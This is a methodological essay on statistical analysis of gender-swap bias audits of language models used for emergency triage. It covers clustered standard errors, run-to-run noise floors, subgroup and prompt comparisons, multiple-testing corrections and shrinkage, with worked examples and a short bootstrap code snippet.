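In Miller's examples, allowing for clustering multiplied the naive standard error by 3.05 in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, by 1.88 in a mathematics test that translates 250 problems into ten languages, and by only 1.10 in another reading test. The adjustment depends on how similar the answers are within a cluster, so nobody can know in advance whether it will matter. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers to one question as if they were independent. *evalci (2026)*, a Python library for analyzing evaluations, includes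 clustered standard errors for repeated runs, using methods that its documentation describes as decades old.

The right unit for computing the interval depends on what the auditor wants to generalize to. An audit that uses 10 symptom descriptions, each with 100 combinations of age and vital signs, has 1,000 pairs but only 10 clusters for any claim about symptoms in general. An audit with a single description, such as Wong's headache study, can't produce an interval for other complaints, whichever unit it uses.

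A cluster bootstrap with 10 clusters isn't reliable either. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also produced intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters came close to the stated coverage at every sample size. Adding descriptions helps more than any statistical adjustment.

Clustering by visit has a negligible effect in EQUITRIAGE. The sampling procedure picked 41 visits twice, so the 9,368 original cases come from 9,327 visits. Removing all 82 affected cases changed no F/M ratio by more than 0.02. This check doesn't cover patients who made several different visits, and the bootstrap still treats those visits as unrelated. Resampling by patient would show whether this matters, and it is possible because the hospital database gives each patient an identifier.

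The invented names are a less obvious source of clustering. Young and Matthews drew them from a set of 160, with 20 for each combination of gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups. With 80 female names for 9,346 pairs, each appears in more than 100 pairs on average. If particular names affect a model's decisions, pairs that share a name will tend to flip the same way. The published intervals therefore reflect how the ratio might vary with different patients but the same lists of names. They may be too narrow for a claim about women's and men's names in general, especially for Gemini, whose lean appeared only when name and gender changed together.

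### What the interval leaves out

Redrawing cases can't show what would have happened under a different prompt. GPT-4.1-Nano's baseline ratio is 1.11 [0.98, 1.27]. When Young and Matthews told the same model to ignore demographics, its ratio on the same cases was 0.80 [0.75, 0.85], a clear lean against men. The two intervals don't overlap. Each is a reasonable estimate for its own prompt, and neither gives any hint of the other. (A proper comparison of two prompts needs an interval for the change itself.)

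The serving system (the company and software that run the model) is also fixed. Young and Matthews used Ollama Cloud for Gemini's main results and OpenRouter for its follow-up tests, and acknowledge that the two might behave differently. Bootstrapping answers from one service gives no information about the other.

The interval also applies only to the model version tested. The Gemini model in the audit was a preview release, which its developer can replace at any time. A hospital that installs the successor can't rely on the old interval, however narrow it was.

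An auditor can measure how the ratio varies with the prompt, the service and model updates only by testing several versions of the prompt, using more than one service, and repeating the audit after each update. If the ratios differ by more than their confidence intervals can explain, the range across prompts or services is more informative than any single interval. The auditor should then report the exact prompt, service, model version and date with each ratio.

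## Separating a lean from run-to-run noise

Some decisions in a swap test flip because the model is inconsistent, not because the gender changed. A model's noise floor is how often its decision changes when the same text is run again, and a flip rate is hard to interpret without it.

### Two answers to one text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one according to the temperature setting. At temperature 1, the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a model that gives level 2 a probability of 60% and level 3 a probability of 40% will answer "3" in about four runs out of ten. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time.

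A hosted model often gives different answers when it is sent the same case twice. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Instability Floors* that the model's probabilities can vary slightly between runs. A graphics processor adds up many rounded numbers, and the total depends on the order of addition. That order changes with the number of processors and with the other customers' requests in the same batch. If triage levels 2 and 3 are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide between them. Engineers have built software that removes this variation but runs more slowly, and an auditor usually can't install it on someone else's service.

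### What noise does to each statistic

Suppose a model without noise would flip in 120 of 1,000 pairs, 80 times against the female version and 40 times against the male version. Noise then causes flips in some of the other pairs. If the noise affects both versions equally, about half of these extra flips go against each version.

| Flips added by noise | f | m | Flip rate | F/M ratio | Net difference, in points |
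|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 12% | 2.00 [1.37, 2.92] | +4.0 [1.9, 6.1] |
| 100 | 130 | 90 | 22% | 1.44 [1.10, 1.89] | +4.0 [1.1, 6.9] |
| 400 | 280 | 240 | 52% | 1.17 [0.98, 1.39] | +4.0 [-0.5, 8.5] |

Symmetric noise adds equally to f and m, so it raises the flip rate and pulls the ratio toward 1. The net difference stays centered on 4 points because the extra flips cancel, but its interval widens. In the last row both intervals include parity, so an audit of this size can no longer detect the model's lean, even though the lean is unchanged.

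Ratios from models with different amounts of noise are therefore hard to compare. Nemotron-3-Super, which flipped in 43.8% of pairs, could have a stronger lean than its ratio of 0.92 suggests. If symmetric noise caused flips in 40% of pairs, for example, the remaining flips would number about 90 against the female version and 260 against the male version, a ratio of 0.35. The 40% is hypothetical because nobody has measured Nemotron's noise under the baseline prompt.

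### The evidence on noise in EQUITRIAGE

To measure noise, Young and Matthews ran 500 cases through Gemini-3-Flash twice, with identical text and a temperature of 0. Of the 499 cases with two usable answers, 2 (0.4%, confidence interval 0.05% to 1.4%) received different triage levels, each getting a 3 in one run and a 4 in the other. They conclude that the effects in their audit reflect differences in the input rather than noise.

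That conclusion covers five models, but Young and Matthews ran repeat tests only on Gemini, using a different hosting service from the one used for its main results. They leave repeat tests of the other four models to future work.

The published tables already contain a much larger repeat test, with 9,346 pairs for every model. The blind prompt omits name, age and gender, so both versions of a pair are the same text. A medication that hints at the patient's sex appears in both versions, so it can't explain a difference between their results. Each blind flip is therefore a pair where the model gave different decisions for the same text.

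| Model | Flip rate, baseline prompt | Flip rate, blind prompt (identical texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% [0.4, 0.7] |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% [4.4, 5.2] |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% [11.2, 12.5] |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% [12.8, 14.2] |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% [62.5, 64.4] |

Young and Matthews treat the blind column as a test of whether hiding demographics reduces bias. They report that hiding them worked for Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano, left DeepSeek's flip rate unchanged and made Mistral and Nemotron worse. The column can also be read as a noise floor, though that is an inference from their tables. On that reading, Nemotron became less consistent rather than more sensitive to gender, since neither text mentioned gender.

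On this reading, nearly all of Gemini's baseline flips, and perhaps half of GPT-4.1-Nano's, are responses to the gender swap. For the other three models, the baseline flip rate is not evidence of gender sensitivity, because they changed their answers about as often or more often when the text stayed the same. Nemotron's answers to two copies of the same text differed often enough to count as systematic bias under Young and Matthews's 15% threshold.

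However, the blind prompt is an imperfect guide to noise under the baseline prompt. Age matters in triage, so removing it may leave more cases on the border between two levels. Nemotron's noise must have been lower at baseline, because it flipped in only 43.8% of pairs there, compared with 63.5% under the blind prompt, where noise alone caused the flips.

Noise also can't explain DeepSeek's lean. The reconstructed counts are f = 766 flips against the female version and m = 356 against the male version. Symmetric noise adds to both sides equally, so it can account for at most 2 × 356 = 712 flips, or 7.6% of pairs. The surplus of 410 flips against the female version needs another cause. All five blind ratios have intervals that include 1, as expected for identical texts. DeepSeek's blind ratio of 1.00 is therefore a check on the method and does not show that the prompt removed a bias.

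### Does age carry the rest of DeepSeek's lean?

Young and Matthews also tested removing the name and gender but keeping the age. DeepSeek's ratio was then 1.25, compared with 2.15 in the full swap and 1.00 with the blind prompt. Because the ratio fell to 1.00 only when the age was removed too, they infer that age, alone or combined with the clinical details, accounts for the remaining lean.

The blind-prompt and age-preserving conditions differ in more than age. The blind-prompt condition compared answers to two texts that both lacked a gender. The age-preserving condition used one new answer per pair and compared it with the answer to the original case, which still stated the patient's name and gender. For example, the original described "Keisha, 59-year-old female", while the new text described an unnamed 59-year-old. A lean in that comparison can come from the gender that remained in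 the original.

A rough calculation supports this simpler explanation. Suppose the neutral text serves as the male version when the original patient was a woman, and as the female version when the original was a man. If there are equal numbers of each, half the pairs measure the step from female to neutral and half measure the step from neutral to male. The average is then half the effect of a full swap, wherever the neutral version falls. For DeepSeek, half of 4.4 points is 2.2. The published flip rate of 12.9% and ratio of 1.25 imply a net difference of 1.4 points [0.7, 2.2], which is a little low but compatible.

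Age is also identical in the two versions of every pair, so it can't by itself cause a difference between them. It could change how strongly the model reacts to gender, and DeepSeek's lean does differ between age groups, but testing that requires swapping the gender both with and without the age in the text. If Young and Matthews had compared two neutral texts that both said "59-year-old", the texts would have been identical and the true ratio would have been 1.

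Gemini's results in these tests are also hard to interpret because the service changed between runs, with new answers from OpenRouter compared against original ones from Ollama Cloud. The flip rate was 19.2% when only the gender changed, 18.5% when only the name changed (to another name from the same gender and racial group) and 18.0% when both were removed, all well above the 11.7% for the full swap. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender reinforce each other and steady the model's answers, but the change of service alone could have added flips to all three conditions. The 499 cases in the repeat test also have OpenRouter answers, and comparing these with Ollama Cloud's answers to the same texts would show how many flips the change of service causes.

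### Measuring the floor directly

Bellibatlu and colleagues built FairMedAgent, a test that measures noise floors in clinical AI agents, which take several steps on a case instead of answering one question. They wrote 16 invented cases, some clear-cut and some borderline. For each case, the agent assigned an ESI level, ordered tests, received fixed results, reconsidered, prescribed and documented. They recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient and whether the ESI level was 1 or 2.

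The main model, which its software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, received exactly the same input ten times for each of 16 cases. Ten runs make 45 pairs per case, which gives 4,320 comparisons across the 16 cases and six decisions. The two runs disagreed in 374 of them, a noise floor of 8.7% [5.6, 11.7]. The floor was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care, 7.6% for an urgent ESI level and 14.2% for admission. It was highest, at 17.9%, for advising caution with controlled drugs, but the prompt gave no criteria for that decision, so the disagreement may partly reflect a vague question.

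The disagreement was concentrated in a few cases. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, all ten runs agreed.

The researchers then repeated the test on five more models.

| Model | Floor, all six decisions | Floor, ESI 1-2 or not | Floor at temperature 0, all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 7.6% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 43.9% | 0% |
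| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 26.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 31.0% | 2.7% |

Two tosses of a fair coin disagree 50% of the time, so Llama's disagreement rate of 43.9% means that its choice between urgent and less urgent was close to random in many of these cases. Neither model size nor vendor predicted the floor. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, had the lowest and highest floors, respectively.

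The last column covers models that the researchers ran on their own computer, where setting the temperature to 0 removed all or most of the noise. A seventh model ran on a hosted service, and its repeated answers still differed at temperature 0 in 22 of 960 comparisons (2.3%). These figures come from only 16 cases and are too rough to apply to another audit, but they show that an auditor has to measure the noise floor for the model, decision and settings in use.

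A small pilot shows how easily noise can pass for bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the patient's description in four cases and counted changes across the same six decisions. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of the 24 decisions. Repeating the original description word for word changed 5. (They later found that one prompt had been worded differently in the reference runs, and drew no conclusion about bias from the pilot.)

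### Why extra flips measure a squared effect

Bellibatlu and colleagues show why subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate does not give the effect of gender.

Take a case that a model always puts at level 2 or level 3. Write p for the probability that it puts the female version at level 3, and q for the same probability for the male version. Then:

- two runs of the female version disagree with probability 2p(1 - p)
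- two runs of the male version disagree with probability 2q(1 - q)
- one run of each version disagree with probability p(1 - q) + q(1 - p)

Expanding the last expression gives:

**flip rate = average of the two floors + (p - q)²**

The effect of gender is p - q, but it raises the flip rate above the average floor by only (p - q)². If p is 0.60 and q is 0.50, the floors are 48% and 50%, and the flip rate is 50%. The ten-point effect therefore puts the flip rate only one point above the average floor of 49%. A flip rate no higher than the floor is thus weak evidence that gender has no effect.

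The floor also has to be measured on both versions. If p is 0.70 and q is 0.60, the flip rate is 46%, which is lower than the male version's floor of 48%. An auditor who measured only that floor would find fewer flips than expected from noise alone, even though the two versions differ by ten percentage points.

The net difference, which is the rate of flips against the female version minus the rate of flips against the male version, is p(1 - q) - q(1 - p), or simply p - q. It therefore shows the full effect rather than its square, and there is no noise floor to subtract.

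The formula also shows that a model can disagree with itself more often than its flips cancel out, and DeepSeek's limit of 7.6% applies only to flips that cancel out. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the versions differ in 52% of runs, 36% against the female version and 16% against the male. Only 32% cancel out, yet each version's floor, the rate at which two runs of the same version disagree, is 48%. DeepSeek's floor at baseline could therefore be close to its flip rate of 12.0% even though its lean is real.

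Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which every case had a ten-point effect in the same direction and the auditor ran each version of a case only once. McNemar's exact test detected the effect in 15% of audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When half the cases had a ten-point effect in one direction and half in the other, the test detected an effect in only 5% of audits with 300 cases, although the flip rate was almost the same. A test of direction can therefore miss a model that treats women worse for some complaints and men worse for others. To find such a pattern, auditors need either repeated runs of each case or separate results for groups of cases.

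### Controls that change irrelevant words

Even a model without run-to-run noise may change its decision when the wording changes in ways that have no medical meaning. A gender swap changes several words, so some flips may be caused by the edit itself rather than the change in gender. A random-edit control measures this effect by changing an irrelevant detail instead.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models on 3,000 short cases from ten fields, including healthcare, hiring and lending. As a control, they made 300 pairs of cases that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and the decision differed in about 5% of pairs. Changing a person's name or other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions on average and no more than 4.7% in any field. Changing the prestige of a source changed more decisions, up to 22.6% in finance.

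They take the low demographic figures as a sign that developers' safeguards against demographic bias broadly work. Because of the squared effect, a small but consistent lean would barely raise the flip rate, so this inference is weak. A single baseline also doesn't suit every model. Two of the 11 models never changed a decision in the demographic test, so their baselines are probably far below 5%.

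Basu and Chakraborty also propose making 20 random word substitutions in each case and counting how often the targeted swap causes more flips than the random edits do on average. They call the result systematic if this "win rate" exceeds 55%. By their definition, a case can count as a win only if the targeted swap flipped it, so the win rate can't exceed the targeted swap's flip rate. No field in their study had a flip rate close to 55%. Comparing the targeted swap's flip rate directly with that of the random edits would be a better use of the same edits.

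As a control in EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews replaced each name with another from the same gender and racial group. DeepSeek flipped in 9.9% of these pairs, with a female-to-male ratio of 1.02. Everything else, including age, gender and hosting service, matched the baseline, so this control is a better guide to DeepSeek's baseline noise than the blind prompt. The full swap raised the flip rate by about 2 points, to 12.0%, but the ratio rose to 2.15. Most of DeepSeek's flips are probably not reactions to gender, but their direction shows its lean.

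### Reading the probabilities behind an answer

An auditor who can see the model's probabilities doesn't need to estimate them from repeated runs. Suppose a model gives the woman a 45% chance of level 3 and the man a 39% chance, with level 2 the only other possibility. At temperature 0 it assigns both to level 2, so the pair doesn't flip, but the probabilities show a lean of 6 points.

*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared these two kinds of evidence by auditing 12 models on standard tests of social stereotypes. Many of the models return a choice with a probability for each option. One commercial model, Jev, answered "can't tell" to 99.5% of the questions that had no right answer, so its choices showed almost no bias. The probability it gave to the other options still leaned toward the stereotype in all 11 categories. When asked whether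 a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave 64% to "can't tell", 36% to the judge and 0% to the cook.

A hidden lean of this kind hasn't changed anyone's triage level, but it could if the prompt or temperature changed. Many services don't reveal probabilities, though. And when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a level, the level's probability depends on the reasoning written in that run, so repeated runs are still necessary.

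Mozo Quesada and colleagues also repeated their tests with the questions shuffled into different batches. This changed 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions overall, and up to 4.2% for the least stable model. Swapping the order of the answer options changed far more, up to 72.6% for one model in one category. A model can therefore give the same answer on every run and still depend heavily on an arbitrary feature of the prompt, so repeating the prompt unchanged can't detect this dependence.

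None of the 454,372 decisions made with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed between shuffles. Stable answers can still be unfair, and for two of the models, high-confidence answers usually followed stereotypes more than low-confidence ones did.

### When noise has a direction

Noise caused by the text itself can push answers in one direction, but noise between two runs can't favor women or men when both runs use identical text.

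Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, show that noise can shift a model's verdicts mostly in one direction. They asked four models to judge whether short passages took a side in a question that invited a stereotype, then added typing errors and asked again. With errors in roughly a quarter of the words, Llama 3.1 8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and 2 from biased to neutral. GPT-5.4 changed 30 and 24 respectively, which is consistent with symmetric noise. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand the whole passage to reach a neutral verdict, while a fragment is enough to prompt a biased one.

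These models judged text for bias rather than assigning triage levels, but a swap test could go wrong in a similar way. Typing errors that appear in both versions give neither an advantage, but if another AI rewrites a nurse's note to change the patient's sex, it may also correct the spelling, which would benefit only the rewritten version. As with the Bordeaux records, such effects largely cancel if women's and men's original records get equal weight. An auditor can also measure them by having the same AI rewrite some notes without changing the sex.

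The order of the runs can also create an apparent lean. If an auditor runs all the female versions on Monday and all the male versions on Tuesday, and the service changes overnight, the effect of that change will look like an effect of gender.

### A procedure for a swap test

The steps below adapt Bellibatlu and colleagues' recommendations to triage.

1. **Use the deployed settings.** Run the same model version, prompt, service and temperature that the hospital will use. If the hospital's system samples its answers, a test at temperature 0 examines a different system, in which a small change in probability either does nothing or changes the answer every time.
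2. **Run each version several times.** Start a new conversation for every run, mix the female and male versions in random order, and record the time of each run.
3. **Calculate the floor.** Compare runs of the same version with each other, and average the results for the female and male versions. Publish this figure next to the flip rate.
4. **Test the direction.** For each case, compare every female run with every male run. Subtract the share in which the male version is less urgent from the share in which the female version is. The average over all cases is the net difference. Bootstrap whole cases, with all their runs, to get its interval.

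Suppose that in five runs of one case, the female version gets level 3 four times and level 2 once, and the male version gets level 3 once and level 2 four times. Within each version, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs disagree, so the floor is 40%. Of the 25 comparisons between versions, the female version is rated less urgent in 16 and the male version in 1, so the flip rate is 68% and the net difference is +60 points. A single run of each version would most likely have produced one flip against the female version and would not have shown how unstable the case was.

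An auditor needs repeated runs to measure the noise floor or to make a claim about a particular case. One run of each version of a case is enough to estimate the overall direction, and for that purpose new cases are always at least as informative as the same number of repeats. An auditor with a limited budget can therefore run most cases once and repeat only a random sample. Repeating 1,000 of the original EQUITRIAGE cases once on each model would measure a floor of around 12% to within about 2 percentage points. This would add 5,000 answers to the 374,275 that Young and Matthews collected.

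## Reading subgroups and comparing models or prompts

Gemini-3-Flash has an overall F/M ratio of 1.34, but its ratio is 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those aged 65 and over. Someone who saw only the overall figure would overestimate the ratio for younger patients and underestimate it for older ones.

### How the lean varies with age

Young and Matthews publish ratios for three age groups without counts or intervals, but a reader can estimate both. All five models judged the same pairs, so the group sizes are the same for every model, and each model's overall flip rate is the average of its three age-group rates weighted by those sizes. Sizes of about 40%, 29% and 31% of pairs fit the flip rates of all five models and reproduce the overall ratios to within about 0.02. Each group's size and flip rate give its number of flips, which the published ratio splits into f and m. The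 intervals below use the usual standard error, √(1/f + 1/m).

| Model | 18 to 44 | 45 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.87 [1.56, 2.25] | 2.90 [2.26, 3.73] | 1.97 [1.55, 2.50] |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.91 [0.76, 1.09] | 1.66 [1.30, 2.11] | 2.13 [1.69, 2.69] |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.80 [0.65, 0.99] | 1.16 [0.92, 1.46] | 1.68 [1.32, 2.14] |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.83 [0.70, 0.98] | 1.04 [0.84, 1.29] | 0.96 [0.77, 1.19] |
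| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.86 [0.78, 0.95] | 1.05 [0.94, 1.18] | 0.89 [0.80, 0.99] |

GPT-4.1-Nano is the best example of subgroup leans canceling out. Young and Matthews class it as near parity because its overall ratio is 1.11 [0.98, 1.27]. Among patients aged 65 and over, its ratio is 1.68, a stronger lean against women than Gemini shows overall, but the low ratio among younger patients offsets this in the overall ratio.

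The lean against women increases with age in Gemini and GPT-4.1-Nano. Young and Matthews write that it does in DeepSeek too, but DeepSeek's ratio is about the same in the youngest and oldest groups and peaks in between. They contrast the age pattern with that of heart attacks, where the gap in hospital deaths between women and men is widest among younger patients. They suggest that the models may attribute older women's symptoms to harmless causes such as muscle pain or anxiety. Older patients could instead have more of the complaints on which these models lean most, but the audit doesn't break down results by age and complaint together.

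The age pattern also depends on the cases. In Wong's headache study, which included a later Gemini model, the gap was large at age 25 and absent at 65.

### Complaint, acuity and race

Before running any model, Young and Matthews predicted that the disparities would be largest for chest pain and psychiatric complaints. They were right about chest pain, which had the highest ratio for both DeepSeek and Gemini, but the psychiatric ratios were only 1.45 for DeepSeek and 1.20 for Gemini. DeepSeek's chest-pain ratio was 9.10 [4.7, 17.5], from 91 flips against 10. Its next highest ratios were for neurological complaints (3.88), abdominal pain (2.41), other pain (2.30) and respiratory complaints (2.00). Gemini's chest-pain ratio was 4.83, followed by abdominal pain (1.76) and trauma (1.74).

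Chest pain accounts for 81 of DeepSeek's surplus of about 410 flips against the female version. Without the chest pain pairs, about 675 flips against the female version and 346 against the male version remain, a ratio of 1.95 [1.71, 2.22]. The lean is much stronger for chest pain, but fixing only chest pain would leave most of the surplus.

Among patients the nurse had put at level 1, Gemini's flips split 75 to 37, a ratio of 2.03 [1.4, 3.0], its highest at any of the five levels. DeepSeek leaned against women at every level.

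The counts behind the ratios by race are unpublished. DeepSeek's female-to-male ratios are 2.79 for Hispanic patients, 2.47 for Asian patients, 2.14 for White patients and 1.92 for Black patients. The case descriptions never state race, so any effect of race must come through the invented first name or clinical differences between the groups.

### Testing whether two ratios differ

Checking which intervals exclude 1 does not show whether two subgroups differ. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) gives an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. The relative risk of a fracture was 0.67 [0.46, 0.98] for women under 60 and 0.88 [0.71, 1.08] for older women. Only the first result is statistically significant, but the ratio of the two relative risks is 0.76 [0.49, 1.17], which is not good evidence that the treatment's effect differs between the age groups.

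Their method works for F/M ratios from different patients. Subtract one log ratio from the other, and combine the standard errors as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For Gemini's oldest and youngest groups:

1. The ratio of the ratios is 2.13 / 0.91 = 2.34, and its logarithm is 0.85.
2. The combined standard error is √(0.120² + 0.090²) = 0.150.
3. The 95% interval is 2.34 divided and multiplied by exp(1.96 × 0.150), or 1.75 to 3.14.

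Gemini's lean therefore does differ with age, even though its ratio of 0.91 doesn't show a lean against men among younger patients.

Altman and Bland warn against comparing a subgroup with the whole group that contains it, so chest pain should be compared with all other complaints. DeepSeek's female-to-male ratio for chest pain is 4.7 times its ratio for other complaints [2.4, 9.1]. Gemini's result at level 1 is less convincing. Its ratio at that level is 1.58 times its ratio at the other levels [1.05, 2.39], with a p-value of 0.03. Level 1 stands out only because it had the highest of five ratios, and multiplying the p-value by five to allow for that gives 0.15.

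The evidence for racial differences is even weaker. If the audit's racial mix matched the hospital's, DeepSeek's ratio for Hispanic patients is based on about 105 flips and its ratio for Black patients on about 250. The Hispanic ratio is 1.45 times the Black ratio [0.88, 2.41]. This interval includes 1, so even the highest and lowest published ratios are compatible with no difference.

The ratios of two models tested on the same cases are not independent, so comparing them takes a step beyond the formula, which assumes independence. DeepSeek's ratio is 1.60 times Gemini's, and the formula gives an interval of [1.35, 1.91]. This interval is too wide if the two models tend to flip the same cases in the same direction, and too narrow if they tend to flip them in opposite directions. The chi-square tests that Young and Matthews use to compare directions also treat the counts as independent.

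A bootstrap solves the problem by resampling cases and keeping both models' answers to each case together. In the code below, `a` and `b` hold each model's results for the same pairs in the same order. Each result is 1 for a flip against the female version, -1 for a flip against the male version, and 0 for no flip.

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(42)

def log_ratio(s):
    return np.log((s == 1).sum() / (s == -1).sum())

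diffs = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    i = rng.integers(0, len(a), len(a))
    diffs.append(log_ratio(a[i]) - log_ratio(b[i]))
print(np.exp(np.percentile(diffs, [2.5, 97.5])))
```

A reader without the individual pairs can still calculate the widest possible interval by adding the two standard errors instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For DeepSeek and Gemini, this lowers the interval's lower limit from 1.35 to 1.26, which is still above 1, so the finding that DeepSeek leans more strongly doesn't depend on assuming independence.

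### Whether a prompt changed the lean

The same method can compare two prompts on one model. In the table, each change is the new ratio divided by the baseline ratio. The intervals treat the two sets of flips as independent, so they are approximate.

| Model | Baseline ratio | Told to ignore demographics | Change | Step-by-step reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 0.99 [0.82, 1.18] | 1.35 | 0.63 [0.55, 0.72] |
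| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.82 [0.69, 0.97] | 1.00 | 0.75 [0.63, 0.88] |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.72 [0.62, 0.83] | 0.86 | 0.77 [0.67, 0.89] |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.14 [1.00, 1.30] | 1.04 | 1.13 [0.99, 1.29] |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.04 [0.96, 1.14] | 0.90 | 0.98 [0.90, 1.06] |

Telling the models to ignore demographics had no detectable effect on DeepSeek, the model with the strongest lean. It probably reduced Gemini's lean, although the worst-case interval for that change, [0.65, 1.04], includes 1. It overcorrected GPT-4.1-Nano, turning a surplus of about 50 flips against the female version into a surplus of about 400 against the male version.

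Step-by-step reasoning brought Gemini's ratio to exactly 1.00, but only because the model put 93% of cases at level 1 and so was no longer triaging usefully. Young and Matthews rightly treat its fairness results under that prompt as uninformative.

They also conclude that removing name, age and gender brought Gemini's ratio "near" parity, from 1.34 [1.19, 1.52] to 1.22 [0.71, 2.20]. Only the first interval excludes 1, but the second ratio divided by the first is 0.91 [0.52, 1.60]. With only 51 flips left after the removal, the results are compatible with the ratio falling by almost half, staying the same or growing by more than half.

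The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) makes the general point with a starker example. If two identical experiments give p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, their results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart, a difference that chance easily produces, even though the first p-value looks like strong evidence and the second looks like none.

### When there are dozens of ratios

Eight complaints and five models give 40 ratios. If no model leaned toward women or men, about 5% of the intervals, or two, would still exclude 1 by chance. Adding the ratios by race, age and acuity brings the total to 105, and about five intervals would then exclude 1 by chance.

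The largest ratio in such a set is usually an overestimate, because chance helped make it the largest. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) describes this "winner's curse" for medical subgroups and corrects for it. If DeepSeek's true ratio were 2.15 for every complaint, and its flips were spread evenly among them, the highest of the eight observed ratios would typically be about 2.8. A highest ratio of 2.8 would therefore not be evidence that the complaints differ, but DeepSeek's chest-pain ratio of 9.10 is far above that.

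Focusing on significant results has the same effect. With 50 flips, a ratio has to reach about 1.74 before its interval excludes 1. If the true ratio is 1.10, every significant finding of a lean against women is a large exaggeration, and about one significant finding in six shows a lean against men instead. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this exaggeration grows as a study's power falls, and that when power is below 50%, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

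The simplest protection is to name a few hypotheses in advance, as Young and Matthews did for chest pain. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) specified eight tests before examining 960 answers from OpenAI's consumer health tool, and adjusted all eight p-values. The only significant effect was that the tool's advice changed more often when family or friends had played down the symptoms. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the interval for the difference in undertriage between Black and White patients ran from about -8 to +14 percentage points. They acknowledge that this interval is too wide for a firm conclusion, so their description of the tool as resistant to demographic bias is too strong.

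An auditor can apply a stricter standard of evidence to subgroups that nobody named in advance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. For 40 ratios, the multiplier used to calculate each confidence interval rises from 1.96 to 3.23. DeepSeek's chest-pain interval widens to [3.1, 26.7] and still excludes 1. In the age table, 10 of the 15 intervals exclude 1, but three of those no longer do after a correction for 15 tests: GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral at 18 to 44, and Nemotron at 65 and over.

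Bonferroni also discards real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one at or below 5% × (its rank / the number of tests), and flags it and all the smaller ones. Young and Matthews compared the direction of flips in each of the ten pairs of models. Nine comparisons were significant before correction, and six remained so after Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg would keep all nine.

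The choice between them depends on the purpose of the audit. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish flagging groups that a model may harm from certifying groups that it treats acceptably. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they control the false-discovery rate when flagging but require bounds that hold for every group at once when certifying. In an audit of a tool that predicts reoffending, they examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age, and flagged those whose false-positive rate was more than 5 points above average. Setting a threshold like this is more useful than flagging any difference, however small.

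Their simultaneous bounds come from a bootstrap that can be adapted to F/M ratios. In each resample, the auditor calculates how far every subgroup's log ratio has moved from its observed value, in standard errors, and keeps only the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements replaces 1.96 in every interval. Tiny subgroups can account for most of the largest movements, so the auditor should set a minimum number of flips per subgroup. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit framework for clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and warns that a lack of data is not evidence of no disparity. Even with more than 250,000 critical-care admissions, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a small subgroup, defined by age and heart disease, whose high estimate was too uncertain to act on.

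### Shrinking extreme ratios

Corrections for multiple tests widen the intervals but leave an exaggerated ratio where it is. Shrinkage moves the ratio itself toward the overall value, and moves it further when the subgroup has less data:

**shrunk log ratio = overall log ratio + w × (subgroup log ratio - overall log ratio)**

The weight is w = τ² / (τ² + SE²), where SE is the subgroup's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true log ratios across subgroups. If τ is 0.5, about two-thirds of subgroups have true ratios within a factor of 1.65 of the overall one, and DeepSeek's chest-pain ratio gets a weight of 0.69 and shrinks from 9.10 to 5.8 [3.4, 10.1]. If τ is 0.25, it shrinks to 3.6. With many subgroups, an auditor can estimate τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed log ratios, but with eight the estimate will be rough.

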